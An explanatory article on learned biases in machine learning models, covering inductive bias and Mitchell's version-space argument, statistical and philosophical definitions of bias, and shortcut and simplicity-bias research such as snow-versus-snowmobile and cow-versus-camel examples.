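# Learned biases in machine learning models and how they diverge from designers' intentions

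## How training selects one rule among many

The designers of a machine learning model write a learning procedure, which derives the model's rule largely from examples. A learned bias is a model's systematic preference for some outputs, cues or groups over others, judged against a stated standard. It may be harmful, harmless or the reason the model works at all. Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020) describe a simple case in *Bias in Machine Learning*. If every photograph of a snowmobile in a collection also contains snow, a learning algorithm may use snow to detect snowmobiles, even though its designers did not intend this. The model will then have trouble recognising a snowmobile parked indoors.

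### Models, parameters and loss

Programmers can write the rules of an online shop by hand, but not the rules for recognising a cat, because the relation between pixels and abstract categories may be too complicated (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, *Dive into Deep Learning*). Instead, they write a formula, called a model, and use data to set the adjustable numbers in it, called parameters. *The Technology of Outrage* (Bridewell, Bello and Bringsjord, 2024) gives the simple example of a straight line, y = Ax + B, where x is the input, y the output, and A and B the parameters. Each choice of A and B gives a different line, and so a different rule for getting from x to y. A neural network is a much larger formula of the same general sort, often with millions or billions of parameters.

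To learn, the formula also needs a training set and a loss. The training set is a collection of inputs with their correct answers, called labels. The loss is a number that measures how badly the model's predictions match those labels. One common loss is the sum of the squared differences between predictions and labels. Training searches for parameters that make the loss small.

Gradient descent is the usual way to search. Suppose the training set has two examples, x = 1 with y = 2 and x = 2 with y = 4, and both parameters of the line y = Ax + B start at 0. The line predicts 0 for both examples, so the loss is 2² + 4² = 20. The slope of the loss for each parameter, meaning how fast the loss changes as that parameter rises, is −20 for A and −12 for B. Both slopes are negative, so raising either parameter lowers the loss. The algorithm moves each parameter against its slope by a small multiple,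 say 0.05, which makes A equal to 1 and B equal to 0.6. The loss drops to 2.12. A second step gives A = 1.32 and B = 0.78, with a loss of about 0.35. After many more steps, the line approaches A = 2 and B = 0, where the loss is zero. Large networks are trained the same way, except that the slopes are usually computed on a small batch of examples at a time.

The training routine evaluates rules by their loss on the training set, so two rules with equally low loss count as equally good, even if only one matches what the designers intended.

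### Test data and distribution shift

A model could reach zero loss by memorising its training set, so practitioners keep some labelled examples back and measure the model's errors on those. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out what this held-out test estimates: the model's expected error, which is its average error over the whole population that the test examples came from. They give three conditions that suffice for the estimate to hold. The test data must be independent of the model, they must be independent draws from one and the same distribution, and there must be enough of them. (A distribution is the pattern of which inputs turn up, how often, and with which labels.)

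When designers shuffle a collection and split it into training and test data, both parts share the collection's peculiarities. If the snowmobiles in the training images are in snow, those in the test images will be too. A rule that detects snow and a rule that detects snowmobiles can therefore get the same test score, and a larger test set from the same source would not distinguish them. The difference appears only under distribution shift, when the model receives data that differ from its training data.

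Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company used samples from university students instead. A classifier could separate the students from the patients almost perfectly, since the two groups differed in age, hormone levels, diet and much else unrelated to the disease. It would have done just as well on held-out samples from the same groups, but not on the older men the test was meant for, because sick and healthy older men do not differ in those ways.

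In covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct label for any given input stays the same, as when a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs is given cartoons of them. The frequency of the labels can also change, and so can their meaning, as with the names that Americans in different regions give to soft drinks. In an extreme case, the inputs stay the same but every label flips, so that all cats now count as dogs, and inspecting the inputs could not reveal the change. Without some assumption about how the old and new data are related, no method can guarantee that a classifier will work on the new data.

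Ordinary shifts are milder but still reduce performance. *WILDS* (2020) collected ten datasets with shifts from practice, such as tumour images from different hospitals and wildlife photographs from different camera traps. On all ten, models trained in the standard way performed substantially worse on the shifted data than on data like the training set. Hellström and colleagues cite an older comparison of six image collections, in which performance fell by more than half on average when a model was tested on a collection other than the one it was trained on. Both results predate current models and the gaps may well be smaller now, but the reasoning about held-out tests does not depend on the size of the gaps.

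### ImageNet and two kinds of network

Much of the research on learned bias concerns image classifiers, and much of that uses ImageNet, a collection of labelled images organised by WordNet, a database of word meanings. The full version has 14,197,087 images in 21,841 classes, according to *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023). Most researchers use a subset, which *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) puts at over 1.2 million images in 1,000 mutually exclusive classes. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that the field treats ImageNet accuracy as a proxy for progress on image classification in general. But *BioBench* (2025) found that among models above 75% ImageNet accuracy, the correlation between their rankings on ImageNet and on scientific images fell below 0.25, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Researchers have also built shifted test sets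 for ImageNet classifiers. For ImageNet-V2, its makers copied the original test set as closely as they could, to see whether even the mildest shift matters. ImageNet-Sketch replaces the photographs with sketches, paintings and other drawings of the same classes.

A convolutional network processes an image with filters, which are small grids of parameters. It applies each filter at every position, so a filter that responds to a vertical edge in one corner responds to the same edge anywhere in the image. Later layers combine the results into larger patterns. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and lets every patch draw information from every other patch, in proportions that the network computes from the patches' contents. This mechanism, called attention, has no built-in rule that neighbouring patches matter more than distant ones. *Understanding Generalization Requires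 Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) observes that convolutional networks have largely given way to methods with weaker built-in structure.

### Mitchell's argument with eight blocks

In *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980), the computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave the classic explanation of why built-in structure matters even with plenty of data: agreement with the training examples can never be enough to choose a rule. A small example uses objects from *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning* (1995), in which Gordon and DesJardins imagine a learner that must find out which blocks stay put on a table.

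Each block is small or large, blue or red, and a cube or a sphere. Three yes/no attributes make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible blocks. A rule labels each of the eight as stable or not stable, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible labellings, and the learner begins with no preference among them. It now sees five blocks:

- small blue cube: stable
- small red sphere: not stable
- large blue cube: stable
- large red sphere: not stable
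- large red cube: stable

Each labelled example removes half of the remaining labellings, so the count goes 128, 64, 32, 16, 8. Mitchell called the set of remaining labellings the version space. All eight assign the same labels to the five blocks above and differ only on the blocks the learner has not seen.

| A block is stable if it is... | Small red cube | Small blue sphere | Large blue sphere |
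|---|---|---|---|
| a cube, unless small and red | no | no | no |
| at least two of large, blue, cube | no | no | yes |
| blue (if small) or a cube (if large) | no | yes | no |
| blue, or a large cube | no | yes | yes |
| a cube | yes | no | no |
| a cube, or large and blue | yes | no | yes |
| a cube, or small and blue | yes | yes | no |
| a cube, or blue | yes | yes | yes |

Each column has four yeses and four noes, so taking the majority answer of the surviving rules would give a tie on every unseen block. A sixth example would leave four rules, split two against two on each of the remaining blocks. The data determine the answer only for blocks that appear in them.

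Ebtekar and colleagues prove that, with n possible inputs, k possible labels and m inputs observed, k to the power n − m labellings still fit the observations. Exactly k to the power n − m − 1 of these give any particular label to any particular unseen input. For the blocks, the two counts are 8 and 4. For photographs, where almost every possible input is unseen, they are too large to picture. *The Futility of Bias-Free Learning and Search* (2019) works through a modest case with 2¹⁰⁰ possible labellings, of which 2¹⁰ count as good enough. A learner with no bias towards the good ones has a probability of at most 2⁻⁸⁹ of getting at least a one-in-two chance of finding one.

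Some obvious ways of choosing among the surviving labellings do not work. Picking one at random amounts to tossing a coin for each unseen block. Giving all 256 labellings equal probability and updating on the evidence leaves the two labels equally likely for every unseen block. Appealing to what worked on earlier problems runs into the same difficulty. Ebtekar and colleagues treat each past problem as a single data point, repeat the count, and show that past problems alone do not determine the next one either.

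The data in the table do not supply a preference for simple rules. Most people will bring that preference themselves and want to say that cubes are stable, and quite possibly they are right. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate the role of this preference with a function on the numbers 0 to 18 that sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Nearly everyone would guess that it sends 0 to 0, but a cubic formula (with arithmetic that wraps round at 19) fits the same three points and sends 0 to 9. In all, about 288 quintillion functions fit those points. Simplicity also depends on the language used to describe the rules. In a language with one short word for "blue if small, a cube if large", the third rule in the table would be as short as the fifth. Ebtekar and colleagues propose favouring rules that have short descriptions given all the information the learner already has. They acknowledge that this is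 still a bias, and no computer can carry it out in its ideal form.

A learner can't predict anything about unseen cases without some basis for choosing among the rules that fit its training examples, a set known as the version space. Mitchell called this basis bias, defining it as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples, though other writers define the term differently. It is now usually called inductive bias. A given bias may still be a poor one, since, as *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) points out, the version space always contains a rule that gets every new case wrong.

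"Bias" also has two unrelated technical meanings. In a neural network, it is the constant that a neuron, the network's basic unit, adds to the weighted sum of its inputs. In statistics, the bias of an estimator is the difference between its average value over repeated samples and the true quantity.

### Where the choice enters a neural network

Gordon and DesJardins divide inductive bias into representational bias, which determines the rules a learner can express, and procedural bias, which determines the order in which it searches them. In a neural network, the architecture mostly determines which rules the model can express. For example, a model with eight parameters, one for each block, can express all 256 labellings. Training on five blocks adjusts their five parameters and leaves the other three at their starting values, so the model learns nothing about the unseen blocks.

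A single neuron behaves differently because its parameters are shared. Large, blue and cube count as +1, and small, red and sphere count as −1. The neuron multiplies each attribute by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and outputs "stable" if the total is positive. This formula can express seven of the eight surviving rules, but not "blue if small, a cube if large". Under that rule, the small blue sphere and the large red cube need positive totals, while the small red cube and the large blue sphere need negative ones. Both pairs contain the same attributes overall, so they must have the same combined total, which cannot be both positive and negative. If that were the true rule, the neuron could not learn it from any amount of data. Bridewell and colleagues make the same point about a straight line fitted to y = x².

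Convolution is a bias of this kind on a larger scale, since a filter learned in one part of an image applies everywhere. A vision transformer has fewer such constraints built in, so its data and training presumably play a larger part in determining which rule it learns.

The optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, selects among the rules that the architecture allows. Suppose the neuron's parameters all start at zero, "stable" is scored as +1 and "not stable" as −1, and training uses the squared loss. After one step of gradient descent, the constant and the weights for size, colour and shape are in the ratio 1 : 1 : 3 : 5. Colour gets a good deal of weight because it matched the label on four of the five blocks. The model already classifies all five training blocks correctly, but the large blue sphere scores 1 + 1 + 3 − 5 = 0, so the model doesn't classify it either way. After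 the next step, the model classifies it as "not stable", and with a small enough step size the weights eventually settle on shape alone. Stopping as soon as accuracy is perfect would therefore produce a different model from continuing to train. Hellström and colleagues list the settings that affect which function training produces in practice, including the algorithm itself, the learning rate (the size of each step), the batch size, the number of passes through the data and the rule for stopping.

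Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples with their labels unchanged. For photographs, designers commonly crop, mirror or recolour them. Each alteration assumes that the change does not affect the label. Suppose a designer repaints each of the five blocks in the other colour and keeps its label. The small blue cube becomes a small red cube labelled stable, and the two red spheres become blue spheres labelled not stable. The designer has not observed any of these three blocks, but once they are added, "a cube" is the only rule in the table that still fits every example. The assumption can also be wrong. Mirroring is harmless for pictures of cats, but it turns a handwritten b into a d.

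Regularisation penalises some rules more than others. A common form adds a penalty for large weights to the loss, so training favours the rule with smaller weights when two rules fit equally well. A cruder penalty, based on the number of attributes a rule mentions, would again select "a cube" in the table, because it is the only remaining rule that mentions just one. Early stopping has a similar purpose. In the version described in BYU's course slides *Inductive Bias*, training ends once accuracy levels off on a validation set, a portion of the training data set aside for this check. The validation examples share the training set's peculiarities, so early stopping can limit memorisation and still leave the snow detector in place.

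Designers make some of these choices to steer the result, and others for speed or out of habit. Bridewell and colleagues observe that when researchers report a method works well on one kind of data and badly on another, they are seeing inductive biases in the architecture, the optimiser and the loss, and that perhaps nobody fully understands all of these biases.

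## What counts as a bias

Statisticians have the most exact definition of bias. Suppose someone estimates a quantity, such as the average height of a population, from a random sample. A different sample would give a different estimate. The average of the estimates over all possible samples is the expected estimate, and the bias of the method is the difference between this average and the truth:

bias = expected estimate − true value

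The variance of the method is the average squared distance between its estimates and the expected estimate. It measures how much the estimate depends on the particular sample.

### Bias, variance and error

The error of any single estimate has two parts:

estimate − true value = (estimate − expected estimate) + (expected estimate − true value)

The second bracket is the bias, which is the same for every sample. The first bracket changes from sample to sample and averages zero. Squaring the sum gives the square of each bracket plus twice their product. The product also averages zero, because it is a constant times something that averages zero. This leaves

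expected squared error = variance + bias²

An unbiased method with a variance of 9 has an expected squared error of 9. A method with a bias of 1 and a variance of 4 has an expected squared error of 1² + 4 = 5, so it does better even though it is wrong on average.

Shrinking an unbiased method's estimates toward zero introduces bias but can reduce the expected squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance. Suppose the true value is 3, the variance is 9, and every estimate is multiplied by two thirds. The expected estimate falls from 3 to 2, a bias of −1, and the variance falls to 4, so the error falls from 9 to 5. If the true value were 9, the bias would be −3 and the error would rise to 13. Shrinking helps in this example only if the true value is within about 6.7 of zero. *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, by Gabriella Waters and Phillip Honenberger, argues that many biases would reduce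 variance, but that some add more error than they remove. It also notes that a method with equally low variance and less bias would generally be better still.

In machine learning, the estimate is usually the model's prediction for a given input, and the average is over the training sets the designers might have collected. If the labels are noisy, the expected error has a third term, besides bias and variance, that no model can remove. Weight penalties and early stopping can both reduce variance but add some bias. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, note that designers often deliberately choose a statistically biased algorithm to limit the influence of odd or noisy training data.

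The statistical definition works well for the snow detector. Every training set from the same kind of collection would lead to much the same mistake about a snowmobile parked indoors, so averaging over training sets does not remove it. But the definition requires a true value, such as the correct label for a photograph. A question to a chatbot may have many good answers, and there is no true length against which to measure a preference for long ones. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in the average. A model that overestimates the incomes of one group by $5,000 and underestimates those of an equally large group by $5,000 has an average error of zero.

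### Deviation from a standard

Danks and London define bias simply as "deviation from a standard", where the standard may be statistical, moral, legal or of some other kind. The same thing can therefore be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. When they wrote, women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers in the United States and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both professions deviate from the makeup of the population, so both are statistically biased. Whether either is morally biased depends on the right moral baseline and on how the disparity came about.

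They also imagine a self-driving car meant for use across the United States but trained only on data from Pittsburgh. The car may match Pittsburgh driving perfectly and still have picked up local customs that don't apply elsewhere. The same car is then unbiased relative to Pittsburgh but biased relative to the country as a whole.

Standards can also conflict. If the designers of a system for allocating healthcare think the present distribution of care is wrong, they might train the system on data that show the distribution they want. This would make it statistically biased in order to make it morally unbiased. Similarly, the law may forbid the use of a variable that predicts the outcome well, so designers would have to accept a statistical bias to avoid a legal one.

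There is good reason to name the standard when calling a model biased. Hellström and colleagues describe what can go wrong otherwise. Most statistical measures of bias compare a model's output with recorded labels. If the labels are past loan decisions by a prejudiced bank, a model can have equal error rates for every group and still reproduce the bank's prejudice. The bank's decisions are the right standard for a model that predicts what the bank will do, but they may well be the wrong one for a model that advises the bank.

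Danks and London's formula counts any deviation from a standard as a bias, which is very broad. Waters and Honenberger object that it would make any crime a bias, because a crime deviates from the standard of legal behaviour. It would also make an athlete's failed tryout a biased performance, even if only 2% of the candidates made the team. The objection holds against the formula by itself, but most of Danks and London's own examples involve some pattern in the deviations.

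### Kelly's systematic departures

The philosopher Thomas Kelly writes in *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022), as quoted in Public Discourse (2023), that bias involves "a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness". A critical review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of a basketball referee who must decide whether the attacker or the defender committed the foul when two players collide. A referee who tends to favour one team is biased, but an incompetent one who decides at random for both teams makes many mistakes without being biased.

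A biased process differs from a biased outcome. Sampling a single city is a poor way to learn about the United States, but as Public Discourse explains, this biased process has an unbiased outcome if the city happens to represent the country perfectly. A properly random procedure can also sometimes give a misleading result.

Some systematic mistakes don't seem to be biases, such as making the same slip every time one does long division or always mispronouncing the same word. Kelly accepts that these examples count against his view, but replies that he is offering an explication. An explication describes the theoretically important notion closest to a word's ordinary meaning, and may depart from ordinary usage in marginal cases. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thinks Kelly departs too far, and argues that someone who keeps committing the same logical fallacy reasons badly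 but is not biased for that reason.

Part of the dispute is about whether "bias" has a neutral sense. Kelly thinks it does, because calling a coin biased is not a criticism, as it is when we call a judge biased. Berker (2025) argues in *Comments on Kelly* that this distinction fails to protect Kelly's account from the counterexamples. Kelly's reply, *In Defense of Bias*, rejects the suggestion that every neutral use of the word is a misuse. Machine learning researchers have used neutral senses since at least Mitchell's 1980 paper, so the more pressing question for them is which systematic departures to count as biases.

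Kelly himself suggests that bias typically breaks a norm of symmetry, one that requires people to treat like cases alike in whatever respect matters in the context. A referee who favours one team breaks such a norm, but a pupil who forgets to carry a digit does not. The reviewer also imagines a referee who always blames the attacker for a certain foul by the defender, whichever team is attacking, and calls him incompetent but not biased. That judgement seems hasty, because the referee treats the two teams alike but not attackers and defenders, so whether he is biased depends on which comparison one has in mind.

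### Bias as broken symmetry

Waters and Honenberger adopt the symmetry account and apply it to both good and bad biases. They define bias as "violation of a contextually relevant symmetry standard". They say that anyone who calls a system biased should specify which symmetry it breaks and whether breaking it is desirable in that context.

They group the main problems into three kinds of bias. An error bias makes data or a model misrepresent something. For example, if one of four field workers keeps recording inflated values, about a quarter of an ecological dataset will be too high. An inequality bias is a difference in treatment between groups or data points, such as a language model associating "doctor" more strongly with "male" than with "female". A process bias is a departure from an ideal way of working, such as following the rules of probability. Their example is a language model that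 favours the most frequent answers in its training data over rarer but more accurate ones.

The 2024 preprint of *AI Biases as Asymmetries* presents error, unfair inequality and departure from a process ideal as three classes of symmetry violation. In the published version, Waters and Honenberger treat them as three reasons for finding a bias unacceptable. They add that every bias is technically an inequality bias, because "inequality" is another word for asymmetry. The categories can also overlap. If a dataset misrepresents women's shopping habits, that is an error, and if the resulting model is less accurate for women than for men, it is also unfair.

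This definition may not avoid the objection about crime. The preprint describes an error bias as a broken symmetry between a model and the thing it represents. But if a mismatch between a map and a coastline breaks a symmetry, then so does a mismatch between a burglar's conduct and the criminal code, so burglary would again count as a bias. Process biases raise the same problem, since the athlete at the tryout also falls short of an ideal performance. The words "contextually relevant" could exclude such cases, but only with a rule for deciding which symmetries are relevant.

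Kelly's requirement to treat like cases alike is narrower. A burglary need not violate this requirement, so it need not be a bias. But the requirement is too narrow to cover statistical bias. A thermometer that always reads two degrees too high treats all temperatures alike, yet any statistician would call it biased. One way to cover this case without covering burglary is to require symmetry between errors in opposite directions. The faulty thermometer's errors are all in the same direction, so they don't cancel out on average as an unbiased thermometer's would.

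### Four test cases

A coin is biased if its two sides are not equally likely to come up. Antony (2022) explains that a coin can be biased by bending it slightly, which makes it land more often with the concave side up. Nothing is wrong with such a coin, so a definition of bias should not require a fault. The statistical definition still requires a choice of standard, because the share of heads in a series of tosses is an unbiased estimate of that coin's own chance of heads but a biased estimate of one half. A few uneven results do not establish a bias, since a fair coin gives seven or more heads in ten tosses about 17% of the time.

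The definitions differ more sharply on random error. A classifier might mislabel a random 5% of cats as dogs and a random 5% of dogs as cats. Each mistake is a bias on Danks and London's bare formula, because it deviates from a standard, but there is no bias on Kelly's account, because the mistakes are not systematic. Random mistakes can, however, be more common for one group than another. Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, cites a 2018 result by Buolamwini and Gebru that facial recognition algorithms were an order of magnitude less accurate at determining gender for Black women's faces than for white men's. Even if the mistakes about Black women had no further pattern, the gap between the two groups would be systematic.

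Suppose a hospital gives more care to patients at higher medical risk. Waters and Honenberger call this allocation biased but desirable. Under Kelly's requirement it isn't a bias, because high-risk and low-risk patients are not relevantly alike. Both views depend on relevance, but Kelly uses it to decide whether there is a bias, while Waters and Honenberger use it to decide whether the bias is acceptable. Lindloff and Siegert (2025), in *Defining bias in AI-systems*, also rely on relevance. They argue that length and colour are relevant to telling cucumbers from apples, but gender is not relevant to hiring. They call fair differentiation on relevant grounds "good" bias and unfair treatment on irrelevant grounds discrimination. The disagreement about the hospital mostly disappears once someone names the standard, because the allocation is biased relative to equal care for everyone but unbiased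 relative to equal care for equal need.

The same approach helps with a classifier that reflects a real asymmetry in the world. A medical model that predicts more prostate cancer among men than among women is biased if the standard is equal predictions, but it matches the facts. Image searches for chief executives are a harder case. According to Hellström and colleagues, women led only 5% of Fortune 500 companies in 2018, and Google's image search for "CEO" returned mostly men. Google then reportedly changed the algorithm to show more women, which made the results less representative of current chief executives but closer to one idea of how the world should be. Measuring the results can't determine which of these a search engine ought to show.

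A model can also exaggerate a real asymmetry. For example, a classifier might have to label the people in 100 photographs of cooking, 60 of them women and 40 men. It correctly labels half of each group, where the person is easy to identify, but can only guess at the other 30 women and 20 men. Guessing "woman" every time gives the highest accuracy, 80 correct labels out of 100, but labels 80 people as women when only 60 are. Guessing "woman" 60% of the time would keep the proportion right on average but reduce the number of correct labels to about 76. Training a model only for accuracy therefore favours the exaggeration.

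### A working definition of learned bias

These cases suggest defining a learned bias as a trained model's preference, consistent across inputs, for some outputs, cues or groups over others. The preference must also depart from a named standard in a particular direction.

Consistency means that the preference shows up over many inputs, as a bent coin's does over many tosses, even if it doesn't decide every case. A snow detector may still recognise some snowmobiles indoors, as long as it is less likely to recognise them without snow. Consistency alone would make Kelly's problem cases count as biases, so the definition also requires a direction. Making many mistakes is not in itself a bias, but a model that mistakes cats for dogs more often than dogs for cats is biased relative to a standard of equal error rates.

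If a model makes a long-division error that always leaves the answer too small, it has a learned bias towards small answers. Statisticians would accept this description, though other people might resist it. If the error instead makes some answers too large and others too small, with no overall tendency, there is no bias in the size of the answers.

Because a bias has to be defined relative to a standard, one can find a bias in any useful model by choosing a suitable standard. For example, if most of the photographs show cats, a perfect cat detector is biased towards "cat" relative to the standard of giving every label equally often. That claim is true but of no interest. Measurement can establish whether a model has a preference, but not why anybody should care about the standard by which that preference counts as a bias.

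### Learned bias and inductive bias

Inductive bias belongs to the learning method and exists before training, while learned bias belongs to the trained model. If all its photographs of snowmobiles came from a showroom, the same convolutional network would not learn to associate snow with snowmobiles, so its learned bias would change even though its inductive bias stayed the same. Hellström and colleagues similarly use "model bias" for any bias in the finished model, as distinct from the biases that led to it.

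Hellström and colleagues show that designers can reduce an unwanted model bias by increasing the inductive bias. Suppose a bank's loan model makes more mistakes about women than about men. The designers can exclude every rule whose error rate differs between the two groups, then search for the rule with the lowest loss among those that remain. The method now has fewer rules to choose from, so its inductive bias is stronger. The model no longer has unequal error rates, at least on the training data, but the search is much harder.

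Some philosophers define bias in general by its function, which is to produce a definite answer from inputs that leave the answer open. This is close to Mitchell's notion of inductive bias. Kelly's *In Defense of Bias* replies to one critic, Gabbrielle Johnson, that many typical biases do not involve evidence that leaves the answer open. A referee may see a foul clearly and still favour the home team. Learning methods can also go wrong when the data settle the answer, as a single neuron does when it cannot express the correct rule.

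### Intention and harm

Whether a bias is intended is a separate question from whether it does harm. Stinson's example of intended discrimination is gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts to disadvantage some voters. Her example of accidental discrimination is Street Bump, a phone app that detected bumps in the road and reported them to the city for repair. The app was meant to make repairs fairer, but it favoured wealthier neighbourhoods because smartphones were more common there.

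Whether a bias causes harm can also depend on how it is used. Alphabetical order can separate people by ethnicity, even though it seems neutral. Stinson calculates from US census data that 6.8% of people who identified as Asian or Pacific Islander had surnames beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75% of white people. She once supervised a university exam in a hall for the end of the alphabet, where all but one of about 80 students with surnames beginning with Z were Asian. Nobody was disadvantaged, because the hall had the same desks, lighting and paper as the others. In 2020, Toronto-area school boards used alphabetical order to assign pupils to online classes and then could not hire teachers fast enough. Pupils with surnames beginning with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks for lessons to start.

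The grid below applies the two questions to trained models. The electoral example is hypothetical.

| | Not harmful | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Intended** | A hospital's model gives priority to patients at high medical risk | Designers train a model to draw electoral districts that weaken some citizens' votes |
| **Unintended** | A language model associates "prostate" more strongly with "male" than with "female" | A facial recognition system misjudges the gender of Black women far more often than that of white men |

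## Why the learned rule can differ from the intended one

The intended rule is how designers want a model to make decisions, whether or not they have written it down. Training can miss this rule for four reasons. The objective, meaning the loss computed on the designers' labels, may not match what they want. Several rules may fit the training data equally well. The learning method may favour a different rule. Or the designers may never have decided what the right answer is in a given case.

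### Cows and camels

Suppose a training set has 100 photographs of cows on grass and 100 of camels on sand. The animal and the background are both cues, meaning properties of the input that a model could use to decide. A rule based on either cue labels all 200 photographs correctly. If we swap half the backgrounds, so that 50 cows stand on sand and 50 camels on grass, the animal rule still scores 100%, but the background rule gets every swapped photograph wrong and scores 50%.

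The background rule is a shortcut, a learned rule that works on data like the training data but fails where the intended rule would work.

A real network would probably combine the two cues. Suppose it adds *a* for a cow or subtracts *a* for a camel, adds *b* for grass or subtracts *b* for sand, and answers "cow" if the total is positive. In the training photographs the two cues always agree, so any positive *a* and *b* give perfect accuracy. For a cow on sand the total is *a* − *b*, so the answer is right only if *a* is larger than *b*. A model with *a* = 0.51 and *b* = 0.49 therefore scores 100% after the swap, while a model with these numbers reversed scores 50%. As with the snow detector, testing on held-out photographs of the original kind would not distinguish the two models.

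Small changes to the example separate the four sources of the gap.

| Photographs | Animal rule | Background rule | Source of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators label 5 cows on sand as camels | 97.5% | 100% | Objective |
| All cows on grass, all camels on sand | 100% | 100% | Data fit both rules |
| 5 cows on sand and 5 camels on grass, labelled correctly | 100% | 95% | Learning method, if the model still follows the background |
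| A cow and a camel side by side | No answer | Depends on the ground | Unsettled intention |

With the wrong labels, a model that follows the background does better on the objective than one that follows the animal. With the original photographs, the two rules do equally well, so the learning method determines which one the model learns. When the exceptions have correct labels, the animal rule does better, so if the model still follows the background, the data can't be the whole reason.

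An objective can also go wrong even when every label is accurate. Stinson discusses YouTube's recommendation system, which its developers optimised for engagement, such as clicks and watch time. Engagement may have looked like a reasonable stand-in for users' satisfaction, but critics blame it for the system's tendency to recommend increasingly radical videos. Stinson knows of no evidence that the developers anticipated this. Models trained on human ratings have a similar problem, because a rating is also a stand-in for what the designers want.

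### Simplicity bias

When several rules fit the data, neural networks tend to learn a simple one. Researchers call this simplicity bias and have often used it to explain why networks do well on new data. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested how strong this bias is and what harm it can do.

In one set of artificial datasets, a cue is simpler if fewer thresholds are needed to separate the two classes. Each example is a list of 50 numbers, and each number is a cue that gives the correct label by itself. For the one simple cue, the first class has values between 0.1 and 1 and the second has values between −1 and −0.1, so a single threshold separates them. For each of the other 49 cues, the classes alternate across five bands of values, so separating them takes four thresholds.

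Shah and colleagues measured a model's reliance on a cue as the accuracy the model lost when they shuffled the cue's values among the examples, so that the values no longer carried any information about the label. The networks' accuracy fell to chance when the simple cue was shuffled, but didn't change when all the complex cues were shuffled at once. The networks could learn the complex cues, since they reached 100% accuracy when the simple cue was absent from the data. But even with 249 complex cues and one simple one, they used only the simple one.

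In an image version of the experiment, each picture had a handwritten digit above a photograph. A zero always went with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digits, even though one of them could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

Gradient descent probably accounts for part of this. A complex cue might have three bands, with one class always at 0 and the other at −1 or +1 equally often. At the start of training, the examples at −1 and +1 pull the weight on this cue in opposite directions and nearly cancel out, while all the examples pull the weight on the simple cue the same way. The network therefore reduces its loss quickly using the simple cue, which leaves little gradient for learning the complex one. Shah and colleagues prove that in a network with one hidden layer, under certain conditions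 on its size and starting weights, the weights on the complex cue hardly change.

All the cues in these experiments predict the label equally well, so the learning method only chooses among equally accurate rules. In a further experiment, Shah and colleagues made the simple cue less reliable than the others by giving 10% of the examples a value near zero on it, regardless of class. A rule based on this cue gets half of those examples right by chance, so its accuracy is 95%, while a rule based on the complex cues, now with seven bands, can still reach 100%. The networks scored about 94% to 95% on test data and fell to 50% when the simple cue was shuffled, which shows that they relied on the worse cue, as in the third row of the cow and camel table. Their training accuracy was above 98%, so they had presumably memorised many of the exceptions. Trying many combinations of learning rate, batch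 size, momentum and weight penalty did not help.

The result is extreme partly because the data are artificial, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that it holds more widely. Their example is telling white swans from bears, where colour alone would work except for polar bears. But there is no agreed way to count the thresholds needed for "colour" or "shape" in a photograph. Morwani, Batra and colleagues observe in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) that earlier studies used partly synthetic data because the field lacked a general and rigorous definition of a feature.

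### Predictive cues and available cues

A cue may be easy for a network to use because it is simple, takes up more of the image or varies more strongly. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) therefore distinguishes a cue's predictivity, which is the share of examples in which it points to the correct label, from its availability, which is how easily the model can extract it from the input.

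The researchers generated each example from two hidden numbers, a core cue that predicted the correct label 90% of the time and a shortcut cue that did so at most 90% of the time. They mixed both into an input of 100 numbers and made the shortcut cue more available by multiplying its contribution. After training, they tested each model on a grid of 900 points that covered all combinations of the two cues, including those where they conflicted. They calculated from the model's answers how much more closely it followed the shortcut cue than the core cue. They then subtracted the same figure for the statistically best classifier, since some use of a less predictive cue can be justified. The remainder is the shortcut bias, on a scale from −1 to 1.

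When the core and shortcut cues were both 90% predictive, the models relied more on whichever was more available. With a large enough difference in availability, they relied more on the shortcut cue even when it was less predictive, and one such model had a shortcut bias of 0.53. Hermann and colleagues then fixed the shortcut cue at 85% predictivity and 64 times the core cue's strength, and found that deeper networks had a larger bias. Linear networks, which only multiply and add, had relatively little bias.

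Their mathematical analysis gives a formula for how the two properties trade off in very wide networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. Let a be a cue's strength in the input and μ the distance of each class's average from zero on that cue, in standard deviations. The network's output depends more on whichever cue has the larger a × μ. A cue with 90% predictivity has μ = 1.28, and one with 85% has μ = 1.04. The weaker predictor should therefore have more influence once it is about 1.28 / 1.04 = 1.24 times as strong in the input as the better one. The derivation uses several approximations, so this figure is only illustrative. The same analysis finds no bias towards the more available cue in a linear network.

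Hermann and colleagues also tested images. In one experiment, the colours of a circle and a square both indicated the class, and a convolutional network relied more on the larger shape's colour even when it was less predictive. Another experiment used Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds shown against land or water backgrounds, in which the model must classify the bird. With the bird kept 99% predictive, making the background more predictive reduced accuracy on photographs with a mismatched background much more than it would for the statistically best classifier. Shrinking the background, removing patches of it or removing its colour each raised accuracy on the mismatched photographs.

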